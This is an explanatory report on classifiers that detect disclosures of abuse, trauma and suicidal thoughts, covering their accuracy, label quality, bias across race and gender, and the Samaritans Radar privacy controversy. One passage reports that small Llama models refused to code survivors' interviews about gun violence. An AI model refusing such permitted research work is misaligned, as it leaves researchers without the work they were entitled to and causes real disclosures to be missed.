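# Automated detection of mental-health, trauma and abuse disclosures in text: privacy, consent and the costs of misclassification

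## What counts as a disclosure, and who reads it

People write about abuse, trauma and suicidal thoughts in social media posts, texts to helplines, school accounts and conversations with chatbots. Automated disclosure detection uses software to find these passages. The operator, meaning whoever runs the software, may be a platform, a school, a charity or a research team. A platform may want to show a helpline number, a school to warn a counsellor, and a researcher to collect accounts of domestic violence for study. The software is usually a text classifier, a program that estimates how well a piece of writing fits a category.

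Most working systems are designed to detect suicide risk, and most of the published evidence concerns it. Systems for detecting trauma or abuse are fewer and less well documented. Conclusions about them therefore often have to rely on evidence from suicide detection, which is an imperfect guide because someone describing childhood abuse and someone thinking of suicide tonight write differently and need different things.

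### Disclosures and what people mistake for them

A disclosure is a statement in which a person reveals something sensitive about their own life, such as abuse, trauma or suicidal thoughts. In this report, "poster" means the person who wrote the disclosure, on any service.

Software can also make inferences, which are conclusions the poster never stated. For example, if someone writes "third night of cereal, can't face the kitchen", a model trained on the language of depressed people might score them as probably depressed, although they wrote only about dinner.

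Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, used a strict definition of disclosure when they collected Reddit posts in which people name a psychiatric diagnosis as their own. They first searched for posts containing both a first-person diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition, which produced 12,724 candidates. They then removed any statement that expressed doubt, denied the condition, quoted somebody else, attributed the condition to another person, or described symptoms without naming a condition. That left 4,679 posts, about 37%. Rules this strict also exclude real disclosures, such as "Diagnosed bipolar this morning, still in shock", which has no grammatical subject. The researchers also warn that a post does not verify the diagnosis.

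Saxena, Garg and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Understanding Narratives of Trauma on Social Media*, where they used a language model to label 5,561 Reddit accounts of domestic and sexual violence. They dropped their initial categories for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder because only a professional can diagnose these conditions. They labelled nightmares instead, which posters can report themselves.

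Reports about another person and mentions in fiction, homework, news or jokes can also be mistaken for disclosures because they use the same vocabulary. For *#YouToo?* (2019), Ghosh Chowdhury, Sawhney and colleagues collected 5,119 tweets by matching words and phrases common in accounts of sexual harassment. Two annotators, with a third to settle conflicts, found that the writer explicitly recalled their own experience in only 1,126 of them (22%). The others were awareness campaigns, news items, jokes, accounts of what had happened to a friend, and tweets on unrelated subjects.

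Suicide-related phrases are also ambiguous. In *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) had people sort tweets, most of them collected using phrases that suggest suicidal intent, into seven classes. Among the 816 tweets on which annotators largely agreed, 13% showed possible intent, 15% reported a suicide and 30% were flippant.

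### Six sentences, several right answers

A flag is the classifier's decision that a text belongs to its category. Whether the flag is correct depends on what the operator is looking for. The table compares six invented sentences against three plausible targets.

| Sentence | The poster's own abuse, past or present | A child in danger now | The poster's own suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My uncle abused me when I was nine." | Yes | Depends on the poster's age and the uncle's whereabouts | No |
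| "A man assaulted my friend after school on Friday." | No | Yes | No |
| "Depression shaped everything the poet wrote after 1890." | No | No | No |
| "Work is killing me this month." | No | No | No |
| "I don't feel safe at home." | Possibly | Possibly | Not on its own |
| "'I mean to be dead before the thaw,' said Marta." | No | No | No |

A post about a friend's assault is not a disclosure, because the poster is talking about someone else. A researcher collecting first-person accounts should leave it out, but a school counsellor would need to see it.

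The suicide column can be checked against published rules. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) print the instructions they gave a language model that audits conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. The instructions classify "This is killing me" as hyperbole. Suicidal thoughts that a user clearly places in the past do not justify a flag, and neither do reports of child abuse. Under these rules, the auditor should not flag the plainest disclosure in the table, the one about the uncle.

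The essay and the complaint about work get "no" three times, but a school filter that blocks mental illness as a topic would still catch the essay, and an employer measuring burnout would want the complaint.

Marta's line is harder to classify than it looks. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models separates a broad self-harm category, for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, from an intent category, for content whose speaker is engaging in self-harm or intends to. Marta's line plausibly belongs in the broad category. But Marta is the speaker, and software that receives the sentence without the rest of the novel has little evidence that she is fictional.

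On its own, "I don't feel safe at home" could refer to a violent partner, a burglary next door, or fear of what the poster might do when alone. The Ash instructions advise against flagging an ambiguous statement without supporting context. A child-protection service might sensibly flag it and ask what the poster meant.

### Why people disclose online, and how it comes out

Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, summarise earlier research on why people tell strangers such things. Disclosing brings them emotional support, information and a sense of belonging, and lets them raise subjects that stigma or embarrassment keeps them from discussing with anyone nearby. A pseudonym makes all of this easier. The research also shows that posters often misjudge who will see what they write.

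Saxena and colleagues describe further reasons why victims of violence disclose. Some want others to believe and support them, and some have a specific question, such as whether to press charges or whether an incident legally counts as assault.

Anonymity appears to affect what people disclose as well as how willing they are to disclose it. In *Finding safety in the mask*, Wang, Aldkheel and Zhou coded 320 disclosures of domestic violence, half from public Facebook groups, where profiles usually show a real identity, and half from Reddit, where they usually do not. The Reddit posts mentioned 1.79 types of abuse on average, against 1.37 on Facebook. They also included slightly more of the poster's own demographic details, which can help identify a person. The two sites differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to anonymity.

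*Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* (Schwab-Reese and two co-authors, 2019) examines conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteer counsellors answer people in crisis by text message. One of the co-authors was from the service. The study covers all 244 conversations between October 2015 and July 2017 that led to a mandatory report, the report of suspected child abuse that US law requires of certain professionals. The texters were 7 to 17 years old, with an average age of 14.

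In 44.3% of the conversations, the child disclosed abuse in reply to the service's first automatic message. Another 13.5% opened with general family problems, and 10.2% with suicide or self-harm.

In 48.8% of conversations the first disclosure described an event, such as being hit or touched, without calling it abuse. In 40.6% it contained some form of the word "abuse", and in a further 6.6% another definite term such as "rape". A filter that matched only such words would have missed about half of these first disclosures. In a few cases the counsellor was unsure too, and had to ask whether the behaviour was abusive or merely irritating.

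Schwab-Reese then ran the reverse check on 50 random conversations from the whole service that contained "abuse", "abused", "abusive" or "molested". None of the texters used "abuse" for something trivial, but some meant partner violence or substance abuse, and some were asking what the counsellors would keep confidential. More than half of those who described child maltreatment were talking about the past. Others were in trouble at the time but withheld their name or address, some because they feared a parent would find out.

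That last group shows a limitation of the study's main sample, which contains only children who gave enough information for a report, and so perhaps those most ready to be explicit. A classifier trained on their language would learn little about children who hold back.

### From a score to a response

Suppose a woman types to a chatbot, "I keep thinking everyone would manage fine without me," and a classifier gives the sentence a score of 0.83. In OpenAI's moderation models, the score for each category runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning higher confidence. The system flags a text if its score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, so it would flag this same sentence at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

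Slingshot AI's audit shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. The auditing model assessed each conversation four times, and its score was in effect the number of votes for a flag. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, 576 received at least one vote, but a threshold of three votes would have left 258. The company used three votes for its next sample, in December.

Systems handle flagged text in different ways. The OpenAI developer guide advises operators to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions, and mentions queues for human review as one use. A program may also respond on its own, as Ash does when it gives users a crisis line number within the conversation, and nobody else necessarily learns of the disclosure.

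Other systems respond to a flag by sending an alert, a message to a third party. The recipient may be a friend, a parent, a counsellor or the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such system. An adult user names a friend or relative, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, with a link to advice but no transcript.

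After that, the operator can't control the response. The woman's sister may call within minutes, see the message the next morning, or not know what to say.

At least three parties have now handled the sentence, and it may also involve the people it mentions. "My uncle abused me when I was nine" accuses a man who did not write it and does not know that software has processed the accusation. Accounts of abuse often mention other people. Saxena and colleagues had their model label whether a post discussed the abuser in detail and whether it mentioned supporters or unsympathetic people. Sometimes the person mentioned is also the one a system would most obviously alert. In the Crisis Text Line conversations, 49.6% of the children named their mother as a perpetrator and 46.3% their father, so a system that alerted parents by default would often have alerted the abuser.

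### The vocabulary of error

A classifier can produce false positives, which are texts it flags that are not disclosures of the kind sought, and false negatives, which are real disclosures it misses. Stamatis and colleagues checked their auditing model against clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen conversations for suicidal or self-harm content without seeing the model's output.

| | Clinicians confirmed the content | Clinicians found none |
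|---|---|---|
| **Model flagged** | 6 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
| **Model did not flag** | 0 (false negatives) | 589 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the model flags, which in this table is 6 of 6. Specificity is the share of the other texts that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 589 of 594, or 99.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 6 of 11, or 54.5%.

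The 100% sensitivity is based on six conversations, so the true figure could be as low as 54%. Precision was low despite a specificity above 99% because conversations without such content outnumbered the others by 99 to 1. Even a very small error rate among those 594 conversations produced nearly as many wrong flags as right ones.

Every cell in this table also depends on what the model is meant to detect. If one of the 589 unflagged conversations contained the sentence about the uncle, it would count as a true negative here, but it would be a false negative if a charity were using the same model to find survivors of abuse.

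## How classifiers recognise disclosures and how well they do it

Software recognises disclosures in three main ways. The oldest is to search for words on a list. Another is to train a model on texts that people have labelled, so that it learns which patterns go with which label. The newest is to give a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, written instructions to classify the text.

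Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, used all three methods to collect posts about scams targeting older people from Reddit and Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum site. Relatives wrote many of these posts, so they are not quite disclosures, and scams are only one form of abuse. But the project is recent and people checked the output at several stages, so it shows what each method contributes.

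### Word lists

A word list flags any text that contains one of its terms. The list that Wang, Vu and colleagues used on Reddit reduced 1.58 million posts to 118,157. Two people then read 12,353 randomly chosen posts and found that only 1,697 (14%) were about an older person and a scam. On Baidu Tieba, 1,549 of 17,002 posts (9%) were.

Keyword lists produce so many false positives because a word alone doesn't show who did what to whom. "My husband slapped me again" and "the actor slapped the host" both contain "slapped". Lists also miss many disclosures made in ordinary words, such as "He keeps my bank card and checks the mileage on the car", which describes a controlling partner. About half of the children in the Crisis Text Line study first described abuse without naming it.

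In *Identification of Intimate Partner Violence from Free Text Descriptions in Social Media* (2021), Ha, D'Silva and colleagues scored Reddit sentences by their words and word pairs, giving rarer ones more weight. They tested how well the scores separated sentences about partner violence from other sentences, using AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The method did slightly better than guessing with only a few words, and came close to 0.75 with every word and word pair.

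Operators keep using term lists because they can screen millions of posts with little computation before a slower method takes over. Wang, Vu and colleagues' language model later found about 94% of the relevant Reddit posts in its test, but that test covered only the kind of post their list lets through, so the figure leaves out families who described a scam without using a listed term.

### Models trained on labelled examples

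A trained model learns from example messages how much weight to give each word. In naive Bayes, the simplest kind, each word raises or lowers the odds that a message is a disclosure. Suppose 8% of the messages in a training set describe a traumatic event, and "flashback" is 30 times as common in those messages as in the others. The odds for a new message start at 8 to 92. If the message contains "flashback", the model multiplies the odds by 30, giving 240 to 92, or a probability of 72%. The other words adjust the odds in the same way. The model ignores word order, so it still can't tell who slapped whom in a message about a slap.

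Later models represent a whole sentence at once. DETECTIPV, built by Ha and colleagues, uses an encoder that turns any sentence into 512 numbers and gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, such as "He hit me" and "my husband punched me". The team had no labelled collection of victims' accounts, so they trained the tool on items from questionnaires that researchers use to measure partner violence and related matters. Of these items, 355 described violence and 707 were about other things. They tested the tool on Reddit sentences, 326 with violence and 292 without.

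The overall AUROC was about 0.89. Models trained to detect a single type of abuse scored 0.94 to 0.98 for physical abuse, 0.86 to 0.90 for emotional abuse and 0.83 to 0.90 for sexual abuse, depending on the algorithm. People describe physical abuse with specific verbs, such as "hit" and "choke", while emotional abuse often shows only in a pattern of behaviour described across several sentences. For sexual abuse, precision was high but recall was low, though this result is not very firm because there were only 31 training items and 25 test sentences.

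The test was also easier than real use. Ha and colleagues took their violent sentences from the posts that scored highest on 119 violence-related terms, so vaguer accounts were unlikely to be included. Two-thirds of the non-violent sentences came from a debating forum unrelated to relationships. When the non-violent sentences described ordinary relationship trouble instead, AUROC fell to around 0.8, which is the better guide to performance on a forum where people complain about their partners.

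The next step was fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text and training it further on a small labelled set. Ghosh Chowdhury and colleagues did something similar in 2019 for recollections of sexual harassment. They built a three-part language model around the way people write on Twitter and compared it with general-purpose and specialised models.

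*The Language of Trauma* (Schirmer, Leemann and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, looking for descriptions of traumatic events in testimony from genocide tribunals, Reddit posts from a forum on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and questions sent to online counselling services. Its definition of a traumatic event, taken from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, covers actual or threatened death, serious injury and sexual violence, and includes learning that such a thing happened to a close relative. It is therefore wider than a disclosure of the poster's own abuse.

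The table compares GPT-4, given only an instruction, with the fine-tuned model that had the best F1 score on each kind of text. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, and it is low if either is low.

| Text | Share describing trauma | Best fine-tuned model: F1 / AUROC | GPT-4: F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal testimony | 14% | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.94 |
| PTSD forum | 47% | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.82 |
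| Counselling questions | 8% | 0.35 / 0.91 | 0.36 / 0.85 |

The last row shows a high AUROC but a poor F1. This can happen because AUROC reflects only whether true cases tend to score higher than the rest, while F1 reflects what the model flags at its threshold. Where trauma is rare, a model can rank messages well and still flag the wrong ones. On the counselling questions, the fine-tuned model in the table found 27% of the trauma descriptions, and 54% of its flags were correct. Naive Bayes flagged almost everything, which gave it a recall of 99% and a precision of 9%.

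In *Digital Voices of Survival*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, to recognise first-person accounts of abuse. They trained it on 700 hand-labelled Reddit posts, half disclosing domestic violence and half other posts from the same forums. The non-disclosures included news, advocacy and general discussion, which a word list tends to misclassify as disclosures. Accuracy, precision and recall were all about 82%.

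They then ran the model on another 8,313 posts, and it flagged 2,712 of them (33%), whereas half the posts in the test were disclosures. If the model made errors at the same rates on the new posts, only about 22% of those posts were disclosures and only about 56% of the flags were correct. Precision drops here for the same reason as in the audit of the Ash chatbot.

### Instructing a large language model

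With a large language model, a written instruction replaces the training set. Schirmer and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of trauma and told it to answer 1 or 0. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text before it answers, so an operator can compare the probabilities of "1" and "0" to get a score and set a threshold on it, as with any other classifier. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) is an attempt to improve on reading the verdict from this final step when classifying suicide risk, and to ground the verdict in evidence.

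A model's agreement with human annotators depends partly on how its instruction is worded. Schirmer and colleagues discuss a counselling question in which the poster asks whether a parent's daily shouting is emotional abuse. Their fine-tuned model gave weight to words such as "yells" and "abuse", and GPT-4 did not. They suggest that GPT-4 may have kept more closely to the official definition. But the labelling screen for the human annotators listed "severe mental abuse" among the traumatic events, and the GPT-4 instruction printed in the paper leaves it out. GPT-4 and the annotators were working to different definitions, so some of their disagreement does not reflect ability.

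The printed instruction also describes the texts as genocide tribunal transcripts and gives the share of trauma cases as under 20%. If GPT-4 received the same instruction for the PTSD forum, where the share was 47%, the test underestimated how well it can detect trauma there.

Wang, Vu and colleagues compared newer models with human labels on 5,000 posts each from Reddit and Baidu Tieba. Qwen3.7-Flash had a recall of 94% and a precision of 59% on Reddit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a recall of 94% and a precision of 55% on Baidu Tieba. The fine-tuned models missed more, with recall between 72% and 91% across the two sites, but they had better F1 scores because they raised fewer false flags. On Schirmer and colleagues' PTSD posts, GPT-4 also found more of the trauma descriptions than the best fine-tuned model (84% against 78%), but with lower precision (58% against 66%). The same was true on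 the counselling questions, where GPT-4 found 31% of the cases with a precision of 42%, and the best fine-tuned model found 27% with a precision of 54%.

A classifier's test results may not hold for the full collection. Nine per cent of the hand-checked Baidu Tieba posts were relevant, but GPT-5.5 kept only 0.3% when it screened all 1.34 million posts that had passed the word list. Either the checked posts were not typical of the rest or the model behaved differently at scale, so the precision and recall from the test are a weak guide to the final selection.

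Stamatis and colleagues' audit of the Ash chatbot showed the same pattern for suicidal content, with every confirmed case found and nearly half of the flags wrong. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) instead tested whether GPT-4o can grade chatbots' responses to simulated users at risk of suicide. Its agreement with a panel of clinicians was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was stronger for conversations in which the user disclosed a lot or the risk was imminent, although according to the paper these subgroups were small and their results should be treated with caution. If that finding holds up, it is bad news for detection, because a reader would most want help with people who only hint.

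Developers also chain models together. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the first model classifies the clear cases and passes on the uncertain ones. A second model checks those for risk, and a third assesses legal questions if necessary.

Unlike older classifiers, language models can fail by refusing to respond to a text. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used two small Llama models, made by Meta, to code interviews with survivors of gun violence. Some replies were refusals, which the project sorted by searching for words connected with shootings, crime, drugs, profanity and child abuse. Survivors talk about these subjects, so software that treats a refusal as "no flag" would miss some of the accounts it was built to find.

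### From one kind of text to another

Operators seldom have labelled examples from their own service, so they often use a model trained on other data. Schirmer and colleagues tested how well such models work on unfamiliar text by training one on each of several kinds of text and running it on the others.

The model trained on tribunal testimony had an AUROC of 0.97 on new testimony and 0.73 on the PTSD forum. Witnesses in court give an ordered account of events in answer to questions, while people on the forum also write about nightmares, anniversaries and therapy. A model trained on the PTSD forum scored 0.89 on testimony and 0.87 on counselling questions, higher than its 0.83 on the forum itself. The forum is probably a hard test because nearly everyone there writes about trauma but only about half of the posts describe an event. The model trained on counselling questions, which contained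 few examples of trauma, scored 0.88 on its own source and 0.74 on each of the other two.

Training on all the sources together worked about as well as training on the matching one, and for counselling questions it worked better (0.92 against 0.88). An operator with little data of its own would therefore do well to add varied accounts from elsewhere. However, all of these texts were in English and came from courts, a forum and counselling sites. None were school essays or short, fragmentary messages to a friend or a chatbot.

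### Where the labels come from

All these scores measure agreement with labels, so they can be no more reliable than the labels. Most labels in this field come from one of four sources.

Disagreement among human readers limits how much improvement in a classifier can be measured. Schirmer and colleagues had three paid crowdworkers label each of the PTSD and counselling texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the crowdworkers reached 0.63 for the PTSD forum and 0.69 for the counselling questions. When the team compared the crowd's majority vote on the PTSD forum with the labels of two researchers with psychology degrees, the F1 was 0.77. The best model's 0.71 against the crowd is not far below that, so there was little room to measure any improvement from a better model.

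A model's score can depend greatly on who labels the posts it is tested against. Wang, Vu and colleagues also had a language model record how each older person reacted to a warning about the scam. At first its labels matched the human ones poorly, with an F1 of 0.54. Two coders then labelled a new sample of 1,000 posts over several rounds, and the F1 against their labels was 0.89.

In suicide research, annotators often label posts using a clinical scale. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists collections of posts graded with the Columbia scale, which clinicians use to rate how severe suicidal thoughts and behaviour are. The scale makes the labels more consistent, but annotators can't ask follow-up questions as a clinician can in an interview.

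An easier method is to label a post by the forum it appeared in, so that everything in a depression forum counts as written by a depressed person. A model trained this way may learn little more than the forum's usual topics. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that avoided this problem by analysing only what members of mental-health forums had posted elsewhere. That study's F1 scores rarely exceeded 0.5.

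Researchers also rely on stated diagnoses, searching for people who write something like "I have PTSD". *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 papers that predicted mental health from tweets. Of the 119 adequately described datasets, 103 came from searches for words or phrases, and only 16 contained independent information about the person's health. Some of the reviewed papers classified single tweets but reported the results as if they were about people.

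The most reliable labels come from giving questionnaires or clinical interviews to people who have agreed to share their posts. This is expensive, and the resulting samples are small.

Kelley and colleagues showed how much the choice of label matters by using two kinds on the same people. Their 1,006 participants filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and let the researchers analyse a year of their Twitter activity. When the label was the use of depression-related keywords in tweets, the model had an AUROC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89%. When the label was the questionnaire result, the AUROC was 0.57, the sensitivity 52% and the specificity 63%, not much better than guessing. Only half of the people who had used the keywords met the clinical cut-off for depression.

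The first model was good at finding people who tweet about depression. Its labels came from the same tweets it analysed, so those tweets already contained part of the answer. Di Cara and colleagues report a similar case for schizophrenia, where models trained on people's mentions of the illness, or on the accounts they followed, did fairly well on more data of the same kind but poorly on patients diagnosed by clinicians.

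These results concern diagnoses. A reader's judgement is a much better label for disclosures, because a disclosure depends on what the post states, which a reader can see. That judgement still doesn't establish whether the statement is true or whether the poster is in danger now.

### Detecting a statement and inferring a condition

Models do fairly well when the text contains what they are trained to detect. For example, Sabri, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *He gets to be the fun parent*, trained models to recognise when the author of a post about burnout is a mother. The best reached an F1 of 0.91, averaged over mothers and non-mothers. Disclosures of abuse are harder to detect because being a victim is more sensitive than being a mother, and people say it less directly. The scores for physical abuse suggest that models can still recognise plain accounts of events.

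Inferring a condition from people's general way of writing is far less reliable. In their main analysis, Kelley and colleagues trained a model to predict the severity of each person's depression from counts of word categories, such as negative emotion words and present-tense verbs. The model explained 2.5% of the variation in severity among people not included in its training data, while age and gender alone explained 3.9%.

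The weak signal the model picked up was not specific to depression either. It explained 4.1% of the differences in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, a set of traits related to psychosis, both more than it explained for depression, the condition it was trained on. Someone who received an alert from such a system would not know which condition it indicated. Counting word categories is an old technique, and a modern language model might extract more. But Kelley and colleagues saw only small gains for people who had posted much more text, which suggests that much of the limit is due to the tweets themselves.

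Results look better in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020), which studied 223 people who handed over their Facebook archives, including private messages. Of these, 79 had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder, 74 had a mood disorder such as major depression, and 70 were healthy volunteers. Clinicians had confirmed the diagnoses. The models used data from the 18 months before each patient's first psychiatric hospitalisation. They separated volunteers from people with mood disorders with an AUROC of 0.77, volunteers from people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders with 0.76, and the two patient groups from each other with 0.72.

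On data from more than a year before hospitalisation, the models had AUROCs of about 0.7, roughly the same as on data from the last three months. Birnbaum and colleagues see this as a possible early warning sign, but allow that the models may be detecting a lasting trait or a risk factor.

Birnbaum and colleagues had an easier task than Kelley and colleagues. They compared people ill enough to go to hospital with healthy volunteers, while most people in an ordinary population fall somewhere between. They also had private messages, which people edit less than tweets. Black participants made up 49% of the schizophrenia group and 14% of the volunteers, and men made up 67% and 29%, so a model could gain accuracy from differences in language linked to race or sex rather than illness. Birnbaum and colleagues found no link between language and age, sex or race within either group, which counts against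 this explanation, but groups of 70 to 79 people are too small to rule it out.

The researchers also examined 22 people whom the models repeatedly misclassified. In half of these cases, the models had confused one patient group with the other. Medical records showed that seven of the eight people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders whom the models placed in the mood disorder group had significant mood symptoms. Their diagnoses were correct, but the models were also right in a sense, because psychiatric conditions overlap more than single labels allow.

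A system could also try to infer from someone's writing style that they are a victim of trauma or abuse, but the evidence on depression and psychosis gives no reason to expect this to work for individuals.

### Whose words the models misread

A model trained on how some people express distress can fail on people who express it differently. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested this with Facebook users in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, a model that performed well for white people was more than three times less predictive for Black people.

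The model still did poorly when the researchers trained it on Black users' posts. Sunny Rai, the lead author, offers two possible explanations: either the model needs more data from Black users, or Black users do not show signs of depression on social media because they expect stigma. If the second is right, more data will not help, because the signs are not in the posts. *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, which took part in the research, calls for more inclusive datasets, which would address only the first explanation.

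Classifiers don't always perform worst for the same group. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) tested how well large language models detected depression in people of different backgrounds after being given one to five worked examples. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.74 to 0.84 for African American participants, 0.59 to 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.62 to 0.67 for white participants. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither result disproves the other. Operators therefore have to measure which group their own system serves worst rather than assume it.

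The closest work on dialect is about software that detects emotions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines how such software reinforces stereotypes of anger when it classifies African American Vernacular English. A system that labels distress as anger could send a frightened person's post to the moderators who deal with abusive users.

The best evidence on gender comes from a study of abuse detection, *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026). Prama, Fudolig and colleagues rewrote 475 Reddit posts about relationships in four versions each, covering every combination of male and female poster and partner. They then used four language models to classify whether each version described partner violence. Only the genders changed, so any difference in the answers comes from gender or chance. The table gives the share of posts that each model classified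 as describing partner violence.

| Model | Woman writing about a man | Man writing about a woman | Woman writing about a woman | Man writing about a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

Prama and colleagues conclude that men with female partners may need stronger evidence before a model recognises them as victims. The results for the OpenAI model and Grok support this, because both detected violence less often whenever the partner was a woman. For Gemini and Llama, the difference between men and women in mixed couples was less than one percentage point, but both models detected violence more often in same-sex couples. However, when asked whether the partner intended to exert power and control, Llama answered yes for 32%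 of the posts when a woman wrote about a man and 22% when a man wrote about a woman.

The Gemini results for two women and for two men are identical to the second decimal place on all ten questions in the study, which looks more like a copying error than a real result. The paper also names the OpenAI model inconsistently.

The differences between models are larger than those between genders. When the same posts involved two women, the OpenAI model flagged violence in 15% of them and Llama in 40%. Nobody had labelled the posts, so the study can't show which figure is closer to the truth. An operator who switched from the OpenAI model to Llama would get nearly three times as many flags on the same posts.

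Other languages have had less attention. Kelley and colleagues note that social media research concentrates on English-speaking countries, and that people in different cultures behave differently online. The Baidu Tieba results show that a current model can work in Chinese, with recall as high as on Reddit, though the Reddit results came from a different model and different posts. A chatbot also has to respond to the disclosures it detects, and *Same violence, different answer* (2026) looks at how AI responds to coercive control against women in different languages.

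Age is the least studied of these differences, even though schools are among the operators. Participants averaged 30 years old in Kelley and colleagues' study and 24 in Birnbaum and colleagues' study. The children in the Crisis Text Line study were much younger, some only seven. A seven-year-old who is afraid of a parent does not write like an adult on a PTSD forum, so good results on the forum are no evidence that a model would recognise the child's disclosure.

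## Privacy of posts that are already public

Before a classifier can recognise or misread a disclosure, its operator has to get hold of the text. Public posts are the easiest to collect, and the usual justification for collecting them is that the post is public, so scanning it harms no one. That argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can read the post.
2. People who publish a post accept that others may do as they like with it.
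3. Software that scans the post reveals nothing a reader could not already see.
4. If scanning reveals nothing new, it cannot harm anyone.

In 2014, Samaritans, a charity in the UK and Ireland that offers emotional support to people in distress, defended a system that scanned posts by arguing, roughly, that the posts were already public. It suspended the system after nine days, and many of the objections apply to any operator that scans public posts.

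### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free web application for Twitter users. It scanned the public tweets of every account a subscriber followed. According to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, Radar looked for phrases such as "hate myself", "tired of being alone" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Those who answered yes got advice on offering support. Posters received no notice that Radar was scanning their tweets or had sent an alert about them.

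In its launch announcement, Samaritans called Radar an "online safety net" that would give friends a second chance to see a call for help they had missed in a busy feed. Joe Ferns, an executive director at the charity, argued that ignoring such conversations risked "driving them underground". Researchers at Cardiff University had supplied some of the phrases Radar searched for after analysing websites where people express suicidal thoughts. One of the researchers described, in an article on PsyPost, a test with 300 young people that led the team to remove some false positives.

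Digiday's *Post-mortem* reported that about 3,000 people subscribed to Radar within days and that the service was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, over 500 for each subscriber. It also reported that only 4% of the flagged tweets proved genuine. Digiday credited that figure to The Register, a technology news site, and did not explain who checked the tweets or how, so it is a rough indication at best.

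The charity defended Radar mainly on the grounds that the tweets were public. In an email quoted in The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you*, it argued that people tweet knowing that the wider Twitter community can see what they write. It added that Radar skipped private accounts, and that only the subscriber saw the alert and "would have sight of it anyway". In a further statement on 4 November, the charity said that it was not legally responsible for the data passing through the app, and that exemptions would probably apply if it were, because lives were at stake. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on the data-protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, quoted and disputed that statement, arguing that Samaritans could have built the same tool for people who agreed to have their tweets scanned.

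Many of the objectors had mental health problems themselves and used Twitter to find support. Cooper (2014), in *Samaritans suspends app*, reported more than 1,200 signatures on a petition against Radar. The charity already kept a list of accounts for Radar to skip, intended for organisations that often used the trigger phrases. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* describes how the charity opened this list to individuals, who had to write to it to join. Bernal (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, objected that people had to know about the scanning before they could opt out, and that opting out put them on another list, which someone might misuse.

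Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently on 10 March 2015, deleting the data. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) quotes the chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, who conceded that Radar "was not the right online tool".

By then the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had written to the charity. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* reproduces the letter, dated 19 December 2014. The regulator accepted that Samaritans had meant well and responded quickly to concerns, and it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage. It still concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law. Samaritans was responsible for the data because it had decided what the app was for and how it worked.

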